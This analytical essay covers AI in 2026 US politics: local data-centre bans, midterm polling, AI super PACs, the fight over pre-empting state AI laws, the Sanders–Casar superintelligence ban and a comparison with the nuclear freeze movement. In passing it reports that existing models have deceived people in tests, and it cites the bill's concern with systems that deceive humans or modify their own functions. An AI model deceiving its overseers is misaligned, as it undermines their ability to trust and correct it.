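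Small-group research gives some support to a link between the two subjects. The message that did best in the Engagious sessions mentioned both data centres and catastrophes, and listeners evidently did not find the combination odd. But they were reacting to a prepared script, and the research does not show what Ohio voters had in mind when they voted.

These votes were probably mainly about local building, with distrust of AI making the data centres somewhat more unpopular. Voters who rank AI low among national issues can still turn out to stop a data centre. Supporters of a compute cap would be wrong to count all of these voters as allies, since many might be content if the same computers ran in another county.

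### Moving the computers or slowing them down

A local ban is not a compute cap in the legal sense, and the common 25-megawatt limit is not even strict enough to keep out a large training run. Suppose a town allowed a site just below it, full of Nvidia H100 chips, a model introduced in 2022. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, and in practice might perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second:

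25 MW ÷ 1.4 kW = about 18,000 chips

18,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds = about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP a day

At that rate the site would pass 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, in a little over two weeks, or sooner with newer chips. The limit excludes the sites of several hundred megawatts that companies want for their most ambitious models, but residents chose it with electricity in mind.

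Local bans may together act as a cap because developers need sites with a great deal of electricity, and these are scarce. In Bisnow's *Data Center Lobbying Muscle Shifts To Statehouses As Local Battles Boil*, an advocate at Public Citizen says that, because the queue for connections to the Texas grid is long, a delay can make financing fall through or lead a developer to move on. Projects can also fail without a ban. CBS News reports that the company behind the Monterey Park proposal withdrew it before residents voted. Investors must now consider that this could happen almost anywhere, and councils that watched Festus have a reason to refuse proposals. By August, opposition had disrupted the plans of some of the world's richest companies and brought President Trump to the industry's defence, according to *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups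 stand* (Levy, 2026).

One argument that local bans won't reduce total computing power is that developers have many other places to build. The United States has more than 35,000 municipal and township governments, and the November votes produced 20 bans and moratoriums. After the Janesville vote, a Milwaukee business association warned that uncertainty could make investment "move elsewhere", which would leave total computing power unchanged. An industry adviser quoted by Bisnow expected companies to find a way to keep building, and they can also build abroad. If chips are scarcer than buildings, stopping one building only changes where the chips go.

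How much the delays matter depends on how many projects they affect. Suppose the country's AI computing capacity would otherwise double in a year, from 100 units to 200, and local opposition held up a tenth of the new units. Capacity would end the year at 190 and, if it kept growing at the same yearly doubling rate, would reach 200 about four weeks late. If opposition held up half of the new units, the delay would be about five months. Neither delay would stop growth, as a fixed cap would, but many campaigners for slower AI would welcome a delay of five months.

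Local bans on data centres might not limit the work that worries their supporters. A company short of buildings can choose whether to cut research or the service it gives customers, and one racing to develop a better model might well protect the research. The bans could then make AI slower or more expensive for users before they had much effect on the pace of development. They would slow development more if combined with a cap like SB 27's, because a shortage of sites would make it harder for a developer to get round the cap by adding computers for other purposes.

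State laws would limit data centres more effectively than local ones, because a developer cannot avoid them by moving to the next town. New York legislators introduced a bill in February 2026 to halt permits for new data centres for at least three years. By April at least 11 states were considering a pause, and Maine's bill looked likely to become law first, according to Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026). No state held a statewide vote on the question in 2026. The Ohio campaigners hope for one in November 2027, and a proposed Massachusetts initiative, which could be on the ballot in 2028, would require two thirds of local voters to approve each data centre.

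The people who won these votes would find it harder to win in state legislatures. The industry has moved lobbyists to statehouses as the local fights have grown, Bisnow reports, and state legislators can override a town's rules. A resident can attend a village board meeting after work and speak to everyone who will decide, but in the state capital would have to compete with professionals who are there every day.

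## AI in the 2026 US midterm elections

On 3 November 2026, the day of most of the local data-centre votes, Americans elected a new House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and many governors. Democrats won control of Congress. A midterm election, held halfway through a president's term, is a harder test for AI as an issue than a local referendum, because AI has to compete with everything else voters care about.

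### One per cent of voters

After the election Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked people what had driven their vote. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, said at an event that AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, and respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Buchanan gave no percentages for that answer, and the question's wording presupposed that some industry deserved a crackdown.

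The two answers are compatible, since a person can want AI companies curbed and still vote on grocery prices. Other pollsters got very different figures for AI's importance, depending largely on how they asked. The table adds results from Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), which compiles several pre-election polls.

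| Pollster | Question (paraphrased) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | What is the country's most important problem? (open answer) | Computers and technology, 1% |
| Cygnal | What drove your vote? | AI, 1% |
| Gallup | How important is data-centre construction to your vote for Congress? | Extremely important, 30% |
| AP-NORC | Which issues are among the most important to your vote? | AI, 35% |
| CBS News exit poll | Were data centres a factor in your vote? | Major factor, over half |
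| Quinnipiac | Are guardrails on AI important? | Important, 91% |

Gallup's open question measures what comes to mind without a prompt. Cygnal listed AI as an option, but respondents could choose only the main reason for their vote. Neither poll would have recorded any concern about AI from someone who ranked it second, after health care. In early summer, the magazine The Argument let voters name two issues, and 6% included AI.

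AP-NORC's question, by contrast, let respondents name several issues. Of the 1,119 adults it surveyed from 8 to 12 October, 85% put the economy among the most important issues for their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI. These figures add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three of the five. The 35% for AI is a sizeable share, but it is consistent with almost nobody ranking AI first.

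Single-issue questions produce the highest numbers because the interviewer has already chosen the subject. They help show what voters would accept but are a poor guide to what would make them change their vote.

The 1% may slightly understate worry about AI, because people can name a different issue when AI is the cause of their worry. A worker who expects a chatbot to take her job might well answer "the economy". Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same event as Buchanan that voters weren't angry about any one thing happening with AI, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. Young union members in Michigan, who might not have picked "AI" from a list, told him they were afraid for careers they had only just begun.

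Even 1% of voters can also matter in a close race. If all of them had switched from one party to the other, the margin would have moved by two points. But most of them would probably have chosen the same party anyway, and if only a quarter had switched, the margin would have moved by half a point.

### Whether data centres helped the Democrats

Commentators disagreed about what the exit polls showed the election was about. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) based its headline on the majority of voters who called data centres a top issue. The pollster Lundry (2026), in *Data Center Doldrums*, compared the local votes with three Election Day surveys and concluded that it was an affordability election, in which data centres were the part that voters could see. Lundry has the better case. CBS News's exit poll found that data centres were a major factor for over half of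 voters, but CBS also reports that they were not the most crucial issue. In the Associated Press's voter poll, the economy came first, and about half of voters called the cost of living and government corruption crucial to their choice, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

Data centres could still have helped the Democrats without being anyone's main concern. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) and Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) both argue that they did. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) points out that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all centres of construction that Republicans had long governed. A Hart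 Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, an advocacy group with a stake in the result, sponsored the poll.

But Democrats had many other advantages. President Trump's approval was 32% in a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, and about four in ten voters told the Associated Press that they meant their vote for Congress as a vote against him. An analysis by the group Humans First found that Republican counties with data-centre projects swung away from the party, according to Fox News' *Red counties with data center projects swung away from GOP in midterms* (2026). Republicans lost ground across the country, so this would be strong evidence that the projects changed votes only if these counties swung further than similar ones without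 a project.

In the CBS exit poll, most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so the issue did not matter enough to them to change their votes.

### Two polls on which party to trust

Voters may also have found it hard to vote on AI because they could not tell which party to support. Two polls published a week apart in September differed on which party the public trusted.

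A New York Times and Siena University poll found Republicans ahead of Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). The lead was within the margin of error, so it is safer to call it a tie, but Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including the economy and immigration by seven points each and the deficit by ten. On AI, Republicans led by 15 points among people aged 45 to 64 and by 14 among men, but trailed by 32 among people under 30 and by six among women.

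A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats "a significant advantage" on the issue among 1,074 likely voters. In the survey, 64% said government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, and 26% wanted to leave it to the free market. Rasmussen's results often favour Republicans more than other pollsters' do, so the firm's usual leaning is unlikely to explain the Democratic lead.

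Events may explain some of the difference. Rasmussen began interviewing on 16 September, the day after the Times published its poll, and Trump had spent that week attacking AI "doomers" online. Different wording could also explain it. But the simplest explanation is that few voters had a settled view of either party on AI, so small changes in timing or wording changed their answers. Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map" on AI, and Republicans in Congress as more nuanced than their president.

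AI's low salience, reflected in the 1%, was partly due to the choices on the ballot. Voters who wanted strict limits on AI in November 2026 often did not get to choose between a candidate who clearly offered them and one who clearly did not.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence those choices. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with the candidates it supports.

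Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Public First, founded a few months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that it spend none of the money on elections. Each network had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

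AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Some of this spending was hard for the public to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

This was a contest between two parts of the same industry, funded by a few executives, investors and companies. It resembled democratic competition in some ways, because both sides needed voters, but neither relied on large numbers of citizens for money.

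### Alex Bores's defeat

The largest battle was over Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's RAISE Act. He ran in the Democratic primary for the state's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win in November. Leading the Future chose him as its first target and spent more than $8.1 million against him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the two networks, $21.3 million, which is 42% of everything they spent on primaries.

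Bores lost in June, finishing second to Micah Lasher, a fellow member of the State Assembly. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared about the subject could choose either candidate. Lasher had many other advantages with local Democrats, including his past work as an aide to Jerrold Nadler, the retiring congressman. The result therefore does not show that voters rejected AI regulation, or even that they were voting on it.

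The race also provides little evidence that money moves votes. Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, and he lost. He might have lost by more without it, or the attacks may have worked early, before his allies replied. One race can't settle that, but this one gives no reason to conclude that $15 million buys a seat in Congress for a supporter of AI rules.

Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". This is plausible, though a losing candidate has reason to say it. A legislator's bill on safety plans and incident reports would not normally become a leading story in a congressional primary. The industry's attacks on its author gave journalists a conflict to cover and Bores a reason to talk about AI at every event.

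### Safe seats and a loss in South Carolina

After June the networks became more cautious. By late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance observers told Sledge that the PACs had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest expenditure on a competitive race was $4.8 million, spent through two linked super PACs, to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races also lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

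Some post-election accounts make the AI industry's defeat look larger than it was. Molly White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. But cryptocurrency accounted for about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, including $64 million spent against Sherrod Brown in Ohio. The tally mainly reflects the crypto industry's judgement, in a bad year for Republicans.

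White's later article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), explains that crypto PACs spread small sums among candidates who are bound to win, to reward the candidates' loyalty and improve the PACs' record. Fairshake, the largest of these PACs, won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats looks similar. Money spent where the result is already certain cannot be meant to change votes, so it must be meant to gain the winner's goodwill or to warn other politicians what might happen to them.

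It is harder to establish whether the warning worked, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes punishing lawmakers who push state AI rules as one of the aims of the spending. The strongest evidence against its success is that California's legislators, who had watched the campaign against Bores, introduced much tougher bills than his a month after the election. New members of Congress who took the industry's money have not yet voted on anything, so the spending on safe seats may still prove worthwhile.

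### The fight over barring state AI laws

The industry's main legislative goal, stopping states from regulating AI, had run into trouble long before the midterms. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, in a few paragraphs of President Trump's huge tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas then tied the ban to federal broadband money, so that states that regulated AI could lose funds.

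Officials in both parties opposed the ban. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, as did 17 Republican governors. Children's safety groups and Steve Bannon also fought it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had a particular reason to object because her state, Tennessee, had passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. She agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with exceptions, abandoned the deal almost immediately, and joined Democrats in an amendment to delete the ban. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 in the early hours of 1 July, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep the ban.

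Senators opposed the ban less strongly than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision, which he had defended the day before. Once Blackburn withdrew, the ban was going to fail, and senators had no reason to go on record supporting it. A week earlier, the vote would probably have been close.

Supporters tried again in the autumn by pushing to add the ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Republican governors including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected, and House leaders left it out in December 2025. Trump then signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Leading the Future was still seeking national rules in November 2026.

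In June 2026 only 16% of voters favoured barring state AI laws. This does not show that public pressure defeated the ban in 2025, because the poll came after the vote. Nor does it show that the other 84% opposed a ban. A third of Americans had told Annenberg that they were unsure whether Washington or the states should take the lead on AI. The wording also matters, because many people who think "one national standard" sounds sensible would be annoyed to learn that it meant cancelling their own state's law on chatbots.

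The people who defeated the ban were mostly rival elites. Governors and attorneys general were protecting their own powers, and a senator was protecting an industry in her state. Parents and children's advocates, some of whom had suffered the harms they described, made the ban more embarrassing to support. But a few senators held the decisive meetings over a weekend, and most voters had never heard of the provision. Public opinion probably helped less visibly, because voting against the ban carried no risk with voters, while saving it would have given a senator's opponent an easy advertisement about children and chatbots.

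### Governors who cooled on data centres

Similar calculations may also explain why politicians changed their position on data centres. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both courted the industry. In 2025 Shapiro announced a $20 billion investment by Amazon, and Abbott joined Google's chief executive to announce a $40 billion investment by the company. Mamo noted that both governors became more sceptical as Election Day approached. Abbott lost despite this shift, while Shapiro won another term.

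Mamo took the governors' shifts as signs of growing public resistance, but acknowledged not having seen their internal polling. The governors could have been responding to the cost of new power lines, or to local officials tired of angry meetings. Still, two experienced politicians from different parties moved in the same direction at the same time, while hardly anyone told pollsters that AI would decide their vote.

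The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold offered a reason for such behaviour in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), arguing that legislators have most to fear from latent opinion when voters can notice an effect, connect it with government action, and connect that action with a particular politician. The label "Data Center Darline" was an attempt to make these connections for voters. On this account, Cygnal's 1% could be accurate and politicians could still be right to be nervous, because once an issue tops a poll it is too late to change sides without embarrassment.

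Such anticipation, like Kennedy's fear of the voters over Vietnam, is almost impossible to test, but Arnold's argument is more useful for comparing issues. Voters can link a data centre to politicians because it is a large building with a permit, often a tax break, and a governor who attended the groundbreaking. They have no such way to link a legislator's vote against a compute cap to its effects, unless an AI system later causes a disaster and a challenger looks up the vote. A cautious legislator might support a cap in case that happens, but could just as reasonably guess that it will not happen before the next election.

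Republicans in particular had little reason to extend their new scepticism of data centres to AI models. In October 63% of voters told CNBC that they did not want an AI data centre nearby and only 13% supported one, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). Even among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, 40% opposed a data centre within ten miles of home and 29% supported one. But nearly 55% of the same group wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Republican candidates who turned against data centres were therefore following these voters, but a call to limit training would have displeased about twice as many of them as it pleased.

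## The campaign to ban superintelligence and the nuclear freeze movement

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had proposed such a limit on training six weeks before the midterms. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 September 2026, gave people who wanted a national limit on AI a particular bill to mobilise for. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a post on X from about three weeks before the bill, in which Sanders called it irresponsible to let companies build more advanced AI if their own leaders admitted they were losing control of it.

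### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

The bill would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, explains that a system would count as superintelligent if it outperformed people in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, went further and included systems that "match or exceed" human performance. On 3 September, the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model that its president said might qualify as AGI. Because the summary's definition included the word "match", it might have required the government to ban a product already on sale.

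The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. This is in effect a temporary compute cap, set at a level that the largest Llama 3.1 model passed in 2024. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its rules, so its length is unknown. The head of the department could also change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology developed, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*.

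After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before developing a model and need approval before releasing it to the public. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Existing models have deceived people in tests, so a strict regulator could apply the ban to much more than superintelligence.

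People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees could also lose the right to work in the industry for ten years. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, says companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means dissolving the company.

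Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two of them: Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company. Scholz thought the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Not every safety group supported the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for raising the subject but called for "a more measured approach".

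### Its chances in the new Congress

*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the bill had not advanced since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. He is expected to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, where he could hold hearings on AI and jobs, but the bill was with the Commerce Committee.

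A Democratic majority does not guarantee enough votes for the bill. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day one", but Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support the bill. On the day Sanders and Casar announced it, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a milder alternative that would only produce voluntary guidelines for AI agents, Common Dreams reports.

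Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and President Trump could veto this one. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", a position sharply at odds with a ban. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill is very unlikely to become law before 2029, and its sponsors seem to have the next presidential election in mind as well. Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports that progressives see the ban as a priority for possible presidential candidates.

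Sanders appealed to both experts and voters in making the case for it. In the December speech on the Senate floor, the senator admitted to being "not an expert" and urged Congress to listen to those who were. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, lists some of the people Sanders planned to cite, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of several AI companies and more than 1,000 scientists. Giella reports that Sanders also called the 46 local votes against data centres "an unmistakable message". But those votes were mostly about where companies may build. Port Washington residents, for example, voted on a tax ordinance, not on whether to imprison AI researchers.

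### Signatures on the superintelligence statement

More people have signed a call to ban superintelligence than have marched for a ban. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable.

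The second condition would give citizens a kind of veto. The Sanders–Casar bill does not include it. Its ban is permanent, and its pause ends when officials have finished their work, whatever the public thinks.

The statement passed 15,000 signatures on its first day, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* later reported more than 50,000, and by June 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015. That is a lot for a statement about a technology that does not yet exist, but people anywhere in the world could sign, and it took only a minute or so.

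The institute gathered famous supporters before it invited everyone else. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton, Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, the actor Stephen Fry, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. The list is strong evidence that the idea appeals to people who agree on little else, but weaker evidence of a popular movement, because a funded organisation wrote the text and recruited the first supporters.

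### From sixty protesters to about a thousand

Street protests for a pause are growing but remain small. In June 2025 about 60 people joined a protest by PauseAI, a volunteer network founded in the Netherlands in 2023, outside Google DeepMind's London office. That September a few campaigners went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of them continued for about a month.

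By late 2026 the London protests had grown considerably. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 people at PauseAI's rally on 21 November, while Anadolu Agency's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* reports hundreds. Hundreds marched on 5 December with the climate group Extinction Rebellion and the anti-AI group Pull the Plug UK. Some people probably attended both protests.

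American protests have been smaller where counts exist. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports that about two dozen people demonstrated on 17 September, even after the summer's security incidents. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that a nationwide protest of the same name followed in October, with one of its rallies outside OpenAI's headquarters.

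Membership figures would help show how many people support PauseAI beyond these crowds, but there appears to be no reliable published count of its active members. Even an official total would be hard to interpret, because people can join an online group or mailing list without ever attending a meeting.

Some of the most effective campaigning does not need a crowd. By December 2025 ControlAI had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to support binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, largely by briefing them one at a time, which is a sensible use of a small organisation's money. Fewer than a thousand people had marched in London for a limit on AI by then.

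### The Public Citizen suit

A lawsuit needs even fewer people. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

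Since 2004, private plaintiffs suing under California's unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the business practice they are challenging. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff and resources to counter the practice. A nonprofit may therefore be able to sue without finding an injured customer. It will be much harder to persuade a judge to halt research at five of the world's richest companies over a disaster that has not happened.

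Ralph Nader, who founded Public Citizen in 1971, is the standard example of the skilled advocate in Wilson's entrepreneurial politics. The suit fits Wilson's description well because a few lawyers are acting for a public that has not organised itself. If they won, Californian courts would impose the strictest limit on AI in the country without any citizen having voted on it.

Experts, employees and funded organisations lead nearly all the action for a national limit. That does not make the campaign illegitimate, and it could still grow. In the early 1980s the nuclear freeze, also a technical limit proposed by an expert, drew hundreds of thousands of people into the streets and won votes in nine states.

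### Randall Forsberg's call for a nuclear freeze

Randall Forsberg was an American arms researcher who had worked at a peace research institute in Stockholm and studied defence policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 1980 Forsberg wrote a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and of the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

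Nuclear arms control was at least as technical as limits on compute. Experts argued about how much weight a missile could lift, how many warheads it carried and how accurately they landed. Ordinary people didn't need to follow these arguments to support Forsberg's proposal, because they could back a freeze on arsenals as they stood without deciding which side was ahead.

Peace groups took the proposal to voters almost at once. In western Massachusetts, Randall Kehler, a former teacher who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, led a campaign to put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts. In November 1980 the freeze won 59% of the vote, even though Ronald Reagan, who promised to build more weapons, carried many of the same towns. By March 1982 more than 150 Vermont town meetings had also endorsed the freeze.

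On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 700,000 and a million people marched through New York to a rally in Central Park. It was probably the largest political demonstration the United States had seen. Campaigners also delivered petitions with about 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions to the United Nations.

Ten states voted on the freeze that autumn:

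| State | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 76% |
| Massachusetts | 74% |
| New Jersey | 66% |
| Oregon | 62% |
| Michigan, Montana, North Dakota and Rhode Island | Between about 55% and 60% |
| California | 52% |
| Arizona | About 40%, defeated |

About a quarter of Americans lived in these states, and several large cities, including Chicago and Philadelphia, held votes of their own. The results were not binding, and California's measure only required the governor to write to the president and other federal officials. But politicians could see how their own constituents had voted, without relying on a pollster's wording.

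In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. On 4 May 1983, after weeks of debate, it passed one by 278 to 149. An amendment to that resolution would end the freeze if arms reductions did not follow within a set time. The Senate set its own version aside in October by 58 votes to 40.

### Whether the freeze changed anything

The two governments never agreed to a freeze. Three weeks after the House passed its resolution, it voted for money to develop the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped. Many members evidently wanted to please both the marchers and the Pentagon. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer argued that mainstream politicians helped wind the movement down by taking up the freeze and weakening it. In 1984 Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate for president, supported a freeze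 and lost 49 states.

Other scholars think the movement changed Reagan's policy even though it failed to win a freeze. Lawrence Wittner's *Confronting the Bomb* (2009) credits protesters in America and Europe with pushing Reagan towards arms control. The timing gives this some support. In April 1982, a month after senators introduced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In May he proposed talks on reducing long-range weapons.

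What followed has good competing explanations. Paul Lettow, in *Ronald Reagan and His Quest to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (2005), argues that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and did not need protesters to persuade him. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, was also far more willing to make concessions than his predecessors. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles came several years after the movement's peak and would have been hard to reach without Gorbachev.

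The movement most likely made arms talks more urgent for Reagan and new weapons harder to get through Congress, but did not determine what the talks produced. It may also have had a delayed effect. In 1992 Congress suspended American nuclear tests, which was part of what Forsberg had asked for. Senator Mark Hatfield, a sponsor of the original freeze resolution, helped lead that effort. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since.

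### The memory of war

An obvious explanation for the difference in scale is that people had seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas nobody has seen what a superintelligence would do. Nearly everyone knew about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many older people remembered the war. Trippenbach and colleagues partly explain the success of *The Day After* in the same way.

The Day After is poor evidence about the freeze movement because most of the mobilisation had happened before ABC broadcast the film on 20 November 1983. About 100 million Americans watched it, but it aired nearly a year and a half after the rally in New York and three weeks after the freeze had failed in the Senate.

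Protest against nuclear weapons came in waves. If memory of Hiroshima were the main cause, protest should have been strongest soon after 1945 and then faded. Many Americans campaigned against nuclear tests in the late 1950s, when scientists found radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth. The protests died down after a 1963 treaty moved the tests underground. For most of the 1970s there was no mass movement, although the arsenals were growing and people remembered Hiroshima better than they would in 1982.

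The news changed around 1980. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the Senate never ratified the latest arms treaty, and members of the new administration talked about surviving a nuclear war. T. K. Jones, a Pentagon official, told a journalist that people could protect themselves by digging a hole and covering it with doors and three feet of dirt. Such remarks must have led many people to join the protests.

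The largest European protests of 1981 to 1983 included those in West Germany, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium. War had devastated much of this region, but these were also the five countries where NATO planned to station new American missiles. France had suffered occupation and bombing too, but it was not due to receive any of the missiles and had a much weaker movement. France also differed in other ways, including its pride in having its own bomb. Still, the prospect of a missile base nearby seems to have mattered more than memories of the war. Similarly, proposed data centres mobilise neighbours who have never thought about compute.

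Wartime memories gave the freeze movement an important advantage, probably sparing it a long argument about whether the danger was real. Its opponents said that a freeze would help the Soviet Union, but hardly anyone denied that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. Campaigners against superintelligence still have to persuade some people that the danger exists. However, wartime memories cannot explain why millions of people acted in 1982 and not in 1972.

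### What the AI campaign has and what it lacks

The two movements' support was of very different sizes:

| Form of action | Nuclear freeze | Pause or ban on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 2.3 million by June 1982 | 134,015 by June 2026 |
| Large rally | 700,000 to a million | Hundreds to about 1,000 |
| Statewide votes | Won nine of ten in 1982 | None |
| Congress | Resolution passed the House | Bill in committee |

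A British march would need 200,000 to 300,000 people to match the New York rally relative to population. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Forsberg's call was two years old at the time of the rally and the superintelligence statement was only one year old in November 2026. But campaigners had been calling for a pause on AI since early 2023, and the freeze had won its first elections within about seven months of Forsberg's call.

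The word "freeze" helped the nuclear campaign because it fitted on a badge and meant much the same on every ballot. AI campaigners use several words, including "pause", "ban", "stop" and now "freeze", which stand for different policies. The Sanders–Casar bill contains both a ban and a pause, which are defined differently and end differently. Campaigners could settle on one word fairly easily, but lawyers would still have to define superintelligence, whereas nobody needed a definition of a nuclear warhead.

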